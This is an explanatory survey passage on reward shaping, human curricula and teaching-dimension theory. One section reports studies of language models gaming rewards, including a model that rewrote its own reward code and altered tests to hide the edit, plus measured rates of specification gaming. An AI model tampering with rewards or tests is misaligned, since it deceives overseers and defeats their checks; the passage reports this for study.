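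This was not goal misgeneralization, because the program had learned what the reward function actually favoured. The bonus had changed which behaviour was best.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a remedy in 1999, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, presents with a simplified version of the bicycle. The trainer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from state s to the next state s′ is then

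F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait for them. Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs one.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along any path from s₀ to sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

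Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task ends in a state whose potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same holds for a path that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero. The learner can't change where it starts, so the bonuses shift the total score of every policy by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

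A small example shows the difference from the bicycle's bonus. A learner starts at A and can move to B, then to C. From C it can return to A or finish at the goal. Each move loses 1 point, except the last move to the goal, which earns 10. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). One trainer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A second trainer uses potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C and 9 for the goal.

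| Move | Original reward | With 3 points per forward move | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B to C | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| C to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to goal | +10 | +13 | +13 |
| Total for one lap (A, B, C, A) | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Total for going straight to the goal | +8 | +17 | +17 |

The two schemes differ only in the move from C back to A, where the second trainer takes back the 6 points the learner has gained. Each lap therefore loses 3 points under the second scheme, as it did originally, whereas under the first it gains 3, so the learner always benefits from another lap before finishing. The potential of the goal needn't be zero here because, without discounting, the second scheme adds 9 points to every route from A to the goal, however many laps it includes.

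Skinner's trainer avoided the bicycle's problem without penalizing the pigeon for turning away. She stopped rewarding early approximations once they were no longer needed.

A learner that treated each bonus as something the trainer wanted for its own sake would misread the second scheme as badly as the first. The potentials are better understood as hints about which states are promising. A proof in Wiewiora (2003), *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, supports this reading. Many learning programs estimate the future reward from each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a program that receives potential-based bonuses with one that receives none but has Φ(s) added to its initial estimates for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both programs correct their estimates by the same amounts, and under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions,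 they are equally likely to take any given action next. The bonuses therefore work like initial estimates of how promising each state is, which experience then corrects.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers rewards that a trainer adds to a fixed task, but not changes to the task itself, and most curricula consist of such changes. *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (Randløv, 2000) changes the task, and the best way to ride a bicycle under easier physics may not be the best way under real physics. Always putting the cheese in the corner of a maze also changes the task, and no choice of potentials would make reaching the cheese distinguishable from reaching the corner in that maze.

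The theorem also doesn't determine which policy a learner will have when training ends. Klassen notes that the bonuses shift the value of every policy equally, so a policy that is 2 points below the best with bonuses is also 2 points below it without them. But a learner whose training ends too soon may be much further below the best policy, and how close it gets depends on the bonuses. In the tasks that Wiewiora discusses, where a learner must reach a goal as fast as possible, starting estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find the goal even once grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a world without chance events, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial growth, which is far slower. Since potentials work like starting estimates, a bad choice of potentials can ruin training without changing which policy is best.

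Language models can also get stuck on a policy that isn't the best one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of simple safety tests to text. In its experiments, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were already competent enough to find a strategy that earned a decent reward, and further training locked them into it before they came across the safe strategy. Neither prompting the models to explore nor several technical changes to the training solved this.

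### Do early lessons last?

Experiments on neural networks show that later training often doesn't erase the effects of earlier training, although what remains may not be the early lesson itself. Misleading early stages can therefore still do harm.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. In the paper's most extreme test, a program was learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After it collected 100 data points, the researchers updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone, then resumed normal training. The program had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

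A second experiment tested whether the later data caused the failure, since a program that performs badly also collects poor data. One program was failing because it updated its network nine times per step. The researchers gave the data it had collected to a fresh copy with the same settings, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The data was therefore good enough, but the first network could no longer learn from it.

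To counter primacy bias, Nikishin and colleagues reset some or all of the network's layers at intervals while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the average of the middle half of scores from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. Resets made little difference on tasks that showed no primacy bias. According to the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers now put less weight on early overfitting as the explanation and more on causes that can be measured directly, such as units that stop responding and parameters that grow too large.

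The task stayed the same throughout these experiments. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, changed it partway, which is closer to a staged curriculum. They first trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, then mostly on correctly labelled ones until performance levelled off. Small networks ended up clearly worse than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, while the order hardly mattered for the largest ones. By the end, networks of every size did badly on the random labels, so the early training still hurt the small ones even though they had forgotten most of it.

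Harwani and Zheng found a similar effect in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of their training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models that started with English. The English-first models also saw about twice as much English, which could explain part of the gap, although Harwani and Zheng report that learning mostly leveled off within each half. Mixing some of the later English data into training from the beginning reduced the gap in every case they tested with the largest model. In shaping, a trainer could similarly present the final task occasionally in the early stages, which would also give a learner that reasons about its curriculum a hint of what the tasks are leading to.

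For a language model trained by reward, the longest early stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often leaves a model so close to its pretrained state that a linear approximation around that state describes it well. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which they could control both stages. The more the first stage favoured some digits over others, the longer the network took to learn the rare ones through reward. But when they trained it on the rare digits for long enough, it began to forget the common ones, so early learning isn't permanent.

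All of this concerns how well a network learns later material, not whether it keeps an early goal. A network that learns slowly after a bad start may no longer be pursuing what it was first rewarded for.

### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, addressed that question more directly. They trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, meaning it could satisfy the scoring rule while defeating the rule's purpose. In the first, it could score well by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work counted as done. The researchers did not train the model on the final task, which gave it access to the code that computed its reward.

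After training on the whole series of tasks, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14%. In seven of these it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers retrained the model not to game the early tasks, tampering became rarer but did not disappear.

As in Skinner's series, each stage rewarded a bolder version of the behavior before it, but these stages led away from anything a developer would want. A model that extrapolated from them could arrive at tampering. Alternatively, training may have strengthened a general habit of raising the score by any available means, without the model inferring what the trainers wanted. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

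The researchers also designed the tasks to be gamed, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed evidence on models released up to mid-2025. They rated reward hacking only "weakly plausible" because the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises studies from 2025 which found that the effects of training on minor cheats carried over to new settings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models.

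## How do people choose and order training tasks?

In the Bayesian models, a helpful trainer sets the tasks that would most strengthen the learner's belief in the right goal. Human trainers only partly fit this description. They have habits that the models don't predict, and a learner needs to know those habits to estimate P(T | g), the probability that a trainer with goal g would set the tasks T.

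### Clear cases first

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, studied a case in which theory gives a definite answer. They asked 31 people to arrange photographs of objects along a ruler, from those nobody could pick up with one hand to those anyone could, and to label each one "graspable" or "not graspable". The participants then taught these labels to a humanoid robot by holding up one photograph at a time, using as few as they felt necessary. The robot didn't learn anything and only followed movement with its gaze, so it behaved the same way for everyone.

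If the robot already has the objects ranked by graspability, the two cards on either side of the boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects are enough to teach it the rule. None of the 31 participants taught this way. They used about eight cards on average, and 20 of them started with the object they had rated most graspable. Six started with the least graspable object, five with some other object, and none with an object near the boundary. Given a lesson that starts with the most graspable object, a robot that expected the optimal pair would take that object as the boundary and infer that nothing less graspable than, say, a pencil can be picked up.

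Khan and colleagues distinguished three strategies. Fourteen people (45%) started with the extremes and gradually moved towards the boundary. Another fourteen worked along the ruler from one end to the other, and three (10%) showed only graspable objects. This grouping of people by strategy was rough, because it depended mostly on whether the first two cards had different labels.

Most participants said they had wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why this might be sensible. The robot may not know that graspability is what matters, and may also consider rules about irrelevant features such as colour. Suppose graspability runs from 0 to 1 with the true boundary at ½, and the teacher shows a graspable object at a and an ungraspable one at b. Let c measure how many rules about irrelevant features still fit both cards. If the robot picks at random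 among all the rules that fit, its expected error is

R = [(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

which is lowest when a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1)/2 and b = 1 − a.

With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the best cards lie at the boundary. With nine, c averages 3 and the best positions are 0.94 and 0.06, because cards near the boundary would leave so few rules about graspability that a rule picked at random would almost always be about an irrelevant feature. As the teacher shows more cards, an irrelevant feature is less likely to match all the labels. The average c drops to 0.6 for the second pair of cards and 0.13 for the third, which moves the best position for the graspable card to 0.82 and then 0.70.

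This explanation fits the people who started at the extremes and moved inwards, but it doesn't explain the other two strategies. Khan and colleagues also devised it after seeing the results. It predicts that people would start at the boundary if the objects had no irrelevant features, but the researchers left testing this for a later study.

### What teachers forget to vary

Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, also found that people like to start with a clear positive example. They asked 24 people to use paper shapes to teach a robot the concept of a "house", a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. The size of the shapes didn't matter. Twenty-two people began by showing a house, but only six gave enough information to rule out every other concept the robot was considering.

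The best second example is another house in which every irrelevant feature has changed, but only two people gave an example that informative. Their counterexamples were weaker still, and only about a third were as informative as a counterexample could be. Explaining the ideal method helped only partly. Of ten other people whom Cakmak and Thomaz instructed, seven chose good positive examples, but only one taught a concept in the minimum of five examples.

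Such gaps can mislead a pedagogical learner. If every house has a large roof because the teacher didn't think to vary the size, that learner will conclude that houses need large roofs, whereas a literal learner would leave the question open.

### A curriculum for a virtual dog

In both of these experiments, people chose examples of a single concept. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) instead asked people to choose whole tasks for a virtual dog that learns to follow written commands in a simulated home. The final task was "move the bag to the yellow room", in a home with five coloured rooms and three objects. To prepare the dog, people could choose from 94 simpler tasks in 16 environments. None of these tasks used the final command or the final layout, so the dog could not rehearse the final task.

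The dog's program starts each task by listing the goals it could pursue in that environment. It gives each goal a prior probability based on what it has learned about the words in the command. The dog then acts on the most likely goal. A simulated trainer rewards or punishes some of its moves, and the program uses this feedback as evidence about which goal the trainer is teaching. When the dog completes the task, the program updates what it has learned about the words. A dog that has learned "yellow room" from one command and "bag" from another therefore starts the final task already knowing some of the words in its command.

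Peng and colleagues first tested 800 random curricula, 200 each of one, two, three and four tasks. Curricula of all four lengths reduced the feedback the dog needed on the final task, and longer ones reduced it more. But the practice tasks also required feedback. When this was included, random curricula reduced the total only for the harder of two final layouts, and the reduction was clear only when the trainer made no mistakes and commented on half of the dog's moves.

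For the main experiment, Peng and colleagues recruited 95 online workers and excluded 15 who rushed or twice submitted a single task. The other 80 each designed a curriculum for the harder layout, watched the dog train on it, and then revised it at least once. They could earn a bonus for a good curriculum but never saw a score. The researchers analysed the first and last versions from each person, 160 curricula with an average of 3.4 tasks.

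People concentrated on what the dog would eventually need. In 72.5% of their curricula, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or the yellow room, compared with 55.8% of random curricula. They favoured the simplest environments, which introduced one of these concepts at a time, and some of the most complex, which resembled the final home. They rarely dwelt on those in between. Reversing the on-screen arrangement of the environments did not significantly change these choices. Peng and colleagues also believe that the more skilful designers built on earlier tasks and didn't go back to introduce new kinds of difficulty, but the counts they report show which environments people chose, not the order.

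The human curricula reduced the feedback needed on the final task under all three simulated trainers, including one that gave wrong feedback 20% of the time. With the error-free trainer, the dog also needed less feedback in total than if it had started on the final task. Compared with random curricula, the human ones led to faster learning of the final task but needed more feedback overall. This may be partly because the random curricula were short, averaging only 2.5 tasks. Among the human curricula, those with more of the final task's concepts did better on both measures, which is more convincing than the comparison with random curricula.

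### A program that uses the trainer's habits

A 2017 workshop version of the paper left adapting the program to human trainers for future work. In the 2018 version, Peng and colleagues made the program record the concepts in its training commands. When the program reaches the final task, it finds the concept that came up most often and raises the prior probability of every goal that involves that concept.

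Suppose there are 20 possible goals and four of them involve the yellow room, which was the most common concept in training. The program multiplies the probability of each of these four by 0.13 and the probability of each other goal by 0.03. If all the goals were equally likely before, the combined probability of the four rises from 20% to 52%. Feedback on the final task can still outweigh this increase.

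With the change, the dog needed significantly less feedback to learn the final task from human curricula under all three trainers. Total feedback also fell. Human curricula still worked better than random ones on the final task.

The altered program infers something about the goal from the choice of tasks. Before it has received any feedback on the final task, its belief shifts towards goals the trainer seems to have been preparing it for. The multiplier is a crude stand-in for P(T | g), which the original program left out. But the inference is limited to what a command means in one environment, and the experiment measured only how quickly the dog learned. Both versions of the program go on training until the dog reaches the right goal, so the results don't show whether the altered one would pursue a better goal if nobody corrected it.

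The evidence for the change is also narrow. Peng and colleagues tested the new program on the same curricula in which they had found the habit, all designed for the same final command. The program would infer the wrong goal if a trainer spent most of the lessons on whatever the dog found hardest, or tried to practise every colour equally but accidentally used one slightly more often. It also ignores the order of tasks, although a late task that resembles the final one may be better evidence of the goal than an easy first exercise.

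Two recent studies suggest that human ideas about how to order tasks can help learners. *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks* (2025) found that people learned a perceptual task better when it became gradually harder than when its difficulty was fixed or random. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) tested the order chosen by professional designers by rearranging the six segments of the video game's first level. A program trained on the original order won 94.7% of its games, only slightly more than the 89.0% average for ten random orders but far more than the 48.5% for the reversed order.

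### Showing is different from doing

People also change how they perform a task when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had participants move across a grid to one of three possible goals. They paid some participants for reaching the goal and others for how well a partner could find it after watching them. Participants could reach one goal by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first could also mean heading for another goal, in the lower right corner, so a teacher should go up first. On average, participants who were teaching entered the goals by the more revealing route in 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those paid only to reach the goal.

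In a second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct points, and the participants knew which colours were safe. Participants who only had to reach the goal took efficient routes, while those who were teaching visited more of the safe colours, and some walked back and forth across them. The teachers returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times per round on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

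Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from behaviour. The program is a literal learner, because it treats every route as an attempt to score well. It still recovered the true rewards more accurately from the people who were teaching. The researchers may have helped it by not allowing it to give a positive value to any tile except the goal. Without that restriction, a literal learner could have concluded from all the pacing on orange tiles that they were worth visiting for their own sake.

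### Rewards as messages

People also seem to treat the choice of what to reward as a form of communication. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, gives the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house without trampling the flowers. She gives him a biscuit for every step towards the house. If Fido takes each biscuit to mean "that was right", he will learn the route. But if he only wants biscuits, he will do better by walking back and forth along the path forever, like the bicycle program that rode in circles to collect its bonus.

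To find out which kind of learner people have in mind, the researchers asked participants to react to every possible step on a small grid, on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1 point) to a few treats (1 point). Of the 39 people whose data they used, 36 gave rewards that a dog could exploit by going in a loop. One such loop, up the path, through the flowerbed and back to the start, earned a dog 1.20 points on average.

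People reduced their rewards only slowly as a dog improved. In another experiment, the dog followed a fixed script in which it got better and then performed perfectly for seven days. By then, the loop through the flowerbed no longer earned the dog significantly more than zero, although people still rewarded the steps along the path.

The researchers also had 180 people train programs that actually learned. Some programs tried to collect as much reward as possible, while others treated rewards and punishments as signs of which actions were correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind regularly went into the house. The reward-collecting programs kept repeating loops of moves that earned reward, and their trainers didn't cut those rewards. All the programs were capable of learning the task, since in simulations they did so from a trainer who gave a large reward for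 entering the house and punished wrong turns.

This suggests that a learner trying to infer the trainer's goal shouldn't take the rewards at face value. These trainers wanted the dog in the house, but the policy that earned the most reward from them often kept it outside.

A follow-up suggests that people do not find every learner of the second kind easy to teach. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles leading to a door. The dog had to learn to go to the door from every tile but always started next to it, so the trainer had to drive it away first and then reverse the lesson. Animal trainers do something similar when they reward early steps that they later stop rewarding.

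People did best with dogs that cared only about the immediate reward and gave their latest experience a weight of 90%, succeeding with about half of them. The success rate was 22–25% with dogs that cared almost as much about future rewards as immediate ones, and 26–33% with dogs that treated rewards as signs of correct actions. The task probably explains why the last result seems to contradict the earlier study. Those dogs added up or averaged all the feedback they had received for an action, so they were slow to unlearn the first half of the lesson. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a pupil to respond predictably and at once. A short-sighted dog does this even though it only seeks rewards, because it has no reason to go in loops.

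### How much trainers differ

A learner could reasonably expect a human trainer to start with clear cases, return often to whatever the final task requires, and reward progress as well as success, but these are only tendencies. In more than a quarter of the curricula that Peng and colleagues collected, half or fewer of the commands mentioned a bag or the yellow room. *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011) likewise reports that 44 people teaching a simulated robot varied considerably in how they organised their lessons and tested the robot.

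Because trainers differ, a learner can infer only so much from what its trainer leaves out. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that all the objects on a table are graspable or that only half are, and its teacher ends the lesson without showing an ungraspable one. If every teacher showed both kinds whenever both existed, the robot could be certain that everything is graspable. But in the study by Khan and colleagues, 3 of the 31 teachers showed only graspable objects, although the table held both kinds. If the robot's teacher comes from a similar group, the probability that everything is graspable is only 1/(1 + 3/31), or 91%. All three of these teachers were among the 16 people whom the researchers had allowed to explain their choices in their own words, and for a teacher from that group the probability is 84%.

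A learner can easily detect some of these differences during training. In the 2019 study by Ho and colleagues, most of the people who rewarded isolated steps fell into two groups. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, and punished any step into the flowers. The remaining eight fitted neither pattern. A dog that is praised for walking along the path away from the house can tell that its trainer is probably in the second group, and that the praise means only that it is allowed on the path. The program that Peng and colleagues used similarly learns how a trainer uses feedback while working out what the trainer wants.

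Even a learner that allowed for all this would miss something about human teachers. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025) reports that people were better at discovering the building blocks of a set of sequences when their teachers used simpler examples, as a standard model of teaching predicts. But they learned best from examples chosen by people rather than by the model. The human teachers apparently had expectations about their pupils that the model leaves out.

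## How few examples can single out one concept?

The people who taught a robot which objects it could grasp used about eight cards on average, although two would have been enough. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs, gives minimums like this for many kinds of lesson. The minimum depends on what the learner assumes about the teacher, so comparing minimums under different assumptions shows how many fewer examples a learner needs if it reasons about why its teacher chose them.

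### Teaching sets

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to put some of ten toys in a box. A concept is a set of items, in this case the toys that belong in the box. A labelled example is one toy with a correct "yes" or "no" for whether it belongs. The concept class is all the concepts the robot considers possible, and the trainer knows them too.

Shinohara and Miyano (1991) and Goldman and Kearns (1995) defined a teaching set for a concept as a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a concept is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in it.

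For every rival concept, a teaching set must include at least one example whose label doesn't fit that concept. Similarly, a trainer who wanted to rule out every proxy goal would need, for each one, a task that distinguishes it from the intended goal. A literal learner can use a teaching set as well as a pedagogical learner can, because it only has to eliminate the concepts that don't fit the examples.

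The teaching dimension can be large even for a very simple class. Suppose the robot knows that at most one of the ten toys belongs in the box. The trainer can teach "only the ball" with one example, "ball, yes", but to teach "none of them" she must show all ten toys, because after nine "no" answers the tenth could still belong. With n toys, the teaching dimension is n, the maximum for any class on n items. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, use this class to argue that judging a whole class by its hardest concept is often too strict.

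### Removing the easy concepts first

A person in the robot's place would probably need less help. If the trainer had wanted a particular toy in the box, she would have pointed to it, so if she points to nothing, she presumably wants none.

Recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues proposed in 2011, turns this reasoning into a procedure. It removes the concepts with the smallest teaching sets from the class, then recomputes the teaching sets for the remaining concepts, which now have fewer rivals to rule out. It repeats these steps until the class is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any concept needed when it was removed.

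In the toy class, the ten single-toy concepts need one example each, so they go first. This leaves only "none of them", which needs no examples because there are no other concepts left to rule out. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 with a thousand toys.

For this to work, the learner must assume that the teacher follows the same procedure. When several concepts fit the examples, the learner chooses the one that the procedure removes last, because a teacher of any other concept would have given examples that ruled this one out. Moran and colleagues compare this to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. But the learner's real justification is what it expects of the teacher, and the reduction in examples disappears if that expectation is wrong. If the trainer wants only the ball in the box but labels toys at random, her first example will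 be a "no" nine times in ten, and the robot will conclude that she wants none of the toys. A robot that took the example literally would rule out only one of its eleven possibilities.

The same assumption would cut the lesson on graspable objects from two cards to one. If the robot already knows how the objects rank by graspability, the teacher can show only the least graspable object that the robot can still pick up, and the robot can assume that it can't pick up anything ranked lower. But a robot that expected this one-card lesson would have misread most of the teachers in that experiment, who started with the most graspable object.

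### Ruling out codes

A code could reduce the number of examples even further. The teacher and the learner could number the toys and the concepts in advance, and the teacher could then show toy 7 to mean concept 7, regardless of that toy's label. This is collusion, like agreeing to use a round maze for "cheese" and a square one for "corner". With such a code, the number of examples no longer measures how hard a concept is to teach.

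Goldman and Mathias proposed a test for collusion in 1996, and most models of teaching now follow it. Under this test, the examples must have correct labels, and a learner that identifies a concept from its teaching set must still identify that concept when the teacher adds more examples that fit the concept.

The numbering code fails this test in most classes. Suppose the teacher of concept 7 shows toy 7 and then adds toy 3, correctly labelled. The learner now has the signals for both concepts, and if both concepts fit both examples, it can't tell which one is being taught. Recursive teaching passes the test because extra examples that fit the right concept can only eliminate its rivals.

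In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) acknowledge that collusion has no general definition. They adopt the Goldman–Mathias test and ask how few examples a teacher can need under any method that passes it.

### Non-clashing teaching

Their answer depends on a property they call non-clashing. Suppose a method assigns each concept a set of examples. Two concepts clash if each fits both its own examples and the other's. The method is non-clashing if no two concepts clash.

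A short proof shows that such methods are the best possible. If concepts A and B clash, their combined set of examples contains all of A's examples and fits A, so a learner that passes the test must answer A. By the same argument, it must also answer B. It can't do both, so no method with a clash passes the test.

Conversely, suppose no two concepts clash. The learner can look for a concept that fits every example it has seen and whose own teaching examples are all among them. Two such concepts would clash, so there is at most one, and further examples that fit it don't change the answer. Every non-clashing method therefore passes the test. This makes the non-clashing teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples with which such a method can teach every concept in a class, the minimum for all methods that pass.

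One case from Kirkpatrick and colleagues can be pictured as four rooms on the north, east, south and west sides of a courtyard. A trainer wants a robot to clean two adjacent rooms. Each room belongs to two of the four possible pairs, so a single example always leaves two possibilities. The teaching dimension is 2, and so is the recursive teaching dimension, because there is no easier concept to remove first. Non-clashing teaching needs only one example. The trainer names a room, and the robot cleans that room and the next one clockwise. "North, yes" means north and east. It also fits west and north, but the example for that pair is "west, yes", which doesn't fit north and east, so the two don't clash.

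The robot's preferences now form a cycle. When the trainer names north, it prefers north–east to west–north. When she names east, it prefers east–south to north–east, and so on. Recursive teaching can't produce this cycle because it ranks the concepts in the same order for every lesson.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. Naming the first room anticlockwise would work just as well, but if the trainer used one convention and the robot expected the other, the robot would clean the wrong pair every time. Teacher and learner therefore still have to agree on a convention that the examples don't show.

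In another of the paper's examples, the agreement looks much more like a code. Suppose that any combination of a ball and a bear may belong in the box. One example is enough for each combination:

| Toys that belong in the box | The trainer's one example |
|---|---|
| Neither | Ball, no |
| Ball only | Bear, no |
| Bear only | Bear, yes |
| Both | Ball, yes |

No two rows clash, so the method passes the test. But a robot that hears "bear, no" must conclude that the ball belongs in the box, though nothing about the bear implies this. If the ball and the bear swapped roles in the table, the method would still pass, and "bear, no" would mean that neither toy belongs.

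With more toys, the trainer can divide them into pairs and use this table for each pair. She then needs five examples for any combination of ten toys, whereas classical and recursive teaching need ten. No non-clashing method can do better. If two combinations differ by a single toy, that toy must appear in the examples for at least one of them, or they would clash. Each combination has ten such neighbours, and each example separates it from only one, so the combinations need at least five examples on average.

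Other non-clashing conventions are quite natural. In *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, Simon (2022) considers a tournament in which every player plays every other player once. Each concept is a group made up of one player and everyone that player beat. To teach Anna's group, the teacher names Anna. She may also belong to Ben's group, if Ben beat her, but then Ben doesn't belong to hers, so the two groups don't clash. One example is therefore enough for any group. Simon shows that if coin flips decide the matches, the number of examples recursive teaching needs can grow with the logarithm of the number of players, which is about as many as it can ever need for a class of that size.

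The best non-clashing method can be much harder to find than to use. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether one example per concept is enough, so nobody knows an efficient way to decide this for every class. The same question is easy to answer for recursive teaching.

The optimality result is also restricted to batch teaching, in which the learner receives all its examples at once, as Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) specify in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*. It doesn't cover curricula in which the teacher chooses each task after seeing how the learner did on the last one, or in which the learner draws conclusions from the order.

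### Teaching compared with learning from random examples

To see how much a teacher helps, we can compare the examples a teacher chooses with examples drawn at random. The usual measure of how many random examples a class requires is its VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. A class shatters a set of items if, for every way of labelling those items "yes" or "no", it contains a concept that fits. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

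If at most one toy belongs in the box, the VC dimension is 1, because any single toy could be in or out but no two toys can both be in. If any combination of ten toys is possible, the VC dimension is 10. For a class of VC dimension d and a fixed level of confidence, a learner needs a number of random examples proportional to d/ε to get its error rate below ε. The concept it learns is approximately right, whereas a teaching set identifies the concept exactly.

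The table gives all four measures for the classes discussed so far and for Warmuth's class, named after the computer scientist Manfred Warmuth. This class has five items arranged in a circle. Its ten concepts are the five pairs of neighbours, and each of these pairs together with the item opposite it.

| Concept class | Teaching dimension | Recursive | Non-clashing | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
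| At most one of n toys (n ≥ 2) | n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranked objects, graspable down to some point | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two adjacent rooms out of four | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Any combination of m toys | m | m | m/2, rounded up | m |
| Warmuth's class | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The classical teaching dimension can be far higher than the VC dimension, as the first row shows, but it can also be far lower. Suppose any combination of k toys is possible, and each combination also includes a card with a unique serial number. The teacher can identify any combination by showing just its card, although the VC dimension is still k.

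Recursive teaching has a closer connection with VC dimension. Kuhlmann showed in 1999 that a class with a VC dimension of 1 also has a recursive teaching dimension of 1. For larger VC dimensions, Kuhlmann found classes whose recursive teaching dimension is 3/2 times the VC dimension, and in 2016 Chen and colleagues used a computer search to find some with a ratio of 5/3. This is the highest ratio known, though nobody has proved that the ratio has a limit.

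The best general bound comes from Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*. For any finite class of VC dimension d, they proved that

recursive teaching dimension ≤ 39.3752d² − 3.6330d

The proof builds a teaching set in rounds, and in each round the teacher picks a batch of labelled examples that leaves as few concepts as possible. Hu and colleagues show that the remaining concepts then produce fewer different patterns of labels on small groups of items. After about 4.7d rounds, only one concept is left. Each batch is at most roughly proportional in size to the number of rounds still to come, so the total number of examples grows at most with the square of d. Every class therefore contains some concept with a teaching set of that size. Removing concepts never raises the VC dimension, so the bound also holds at every later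 step of recursive teaching.

The earlier bound, by Chen and colleagues, grew exponentially with d, so the new one is a large improvement for complicated classes. It is very loose for simple ones: when d is 2, the new bound is 150 examples, although Chen and colleagues had already proved that six are enough, and no known class needs more than three. Hu and colleagues also calculate that in a large class drawn at random, the recursive teaching dimension is almost always below the VC dimension.

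### An open question about non-clashing teaching

Non-clashing teaching never needs more examples than recursive teaching, so the quadratic bound applies to it as well. It may also never need more examples than the VC dimension, which would be a much stronger bound. Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked the classes from the literature whose recursive teaching dimension exceeds their VC dimension, including Warmuth's, and found none whose non-clashing dimension exceeds its VC dimension.

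Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still describe the question as open, but they answer it for concept classes built from planar graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and it is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Each concept is a point together with all the points joined to it by a line (its closed neighbourhood). They prove that two examples are always enough to teach these concepts without clashes, or four if the teacher may use only "yes" examples. Bhore and colleagues had previously proved bounds of five and seven.

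The bound of two examples settles the question for this family. If the VC dimension is 2 or more, two examples don't exceed it, and if it is 1, Kuhlmann's result means that one example is enough. Planarity makes the problem easier. Bhore and colleagues point out that any finite class can be written as a selection of closed neighbourhoods in some graph, so an answer for all graphs would also answer the question for every finite class.

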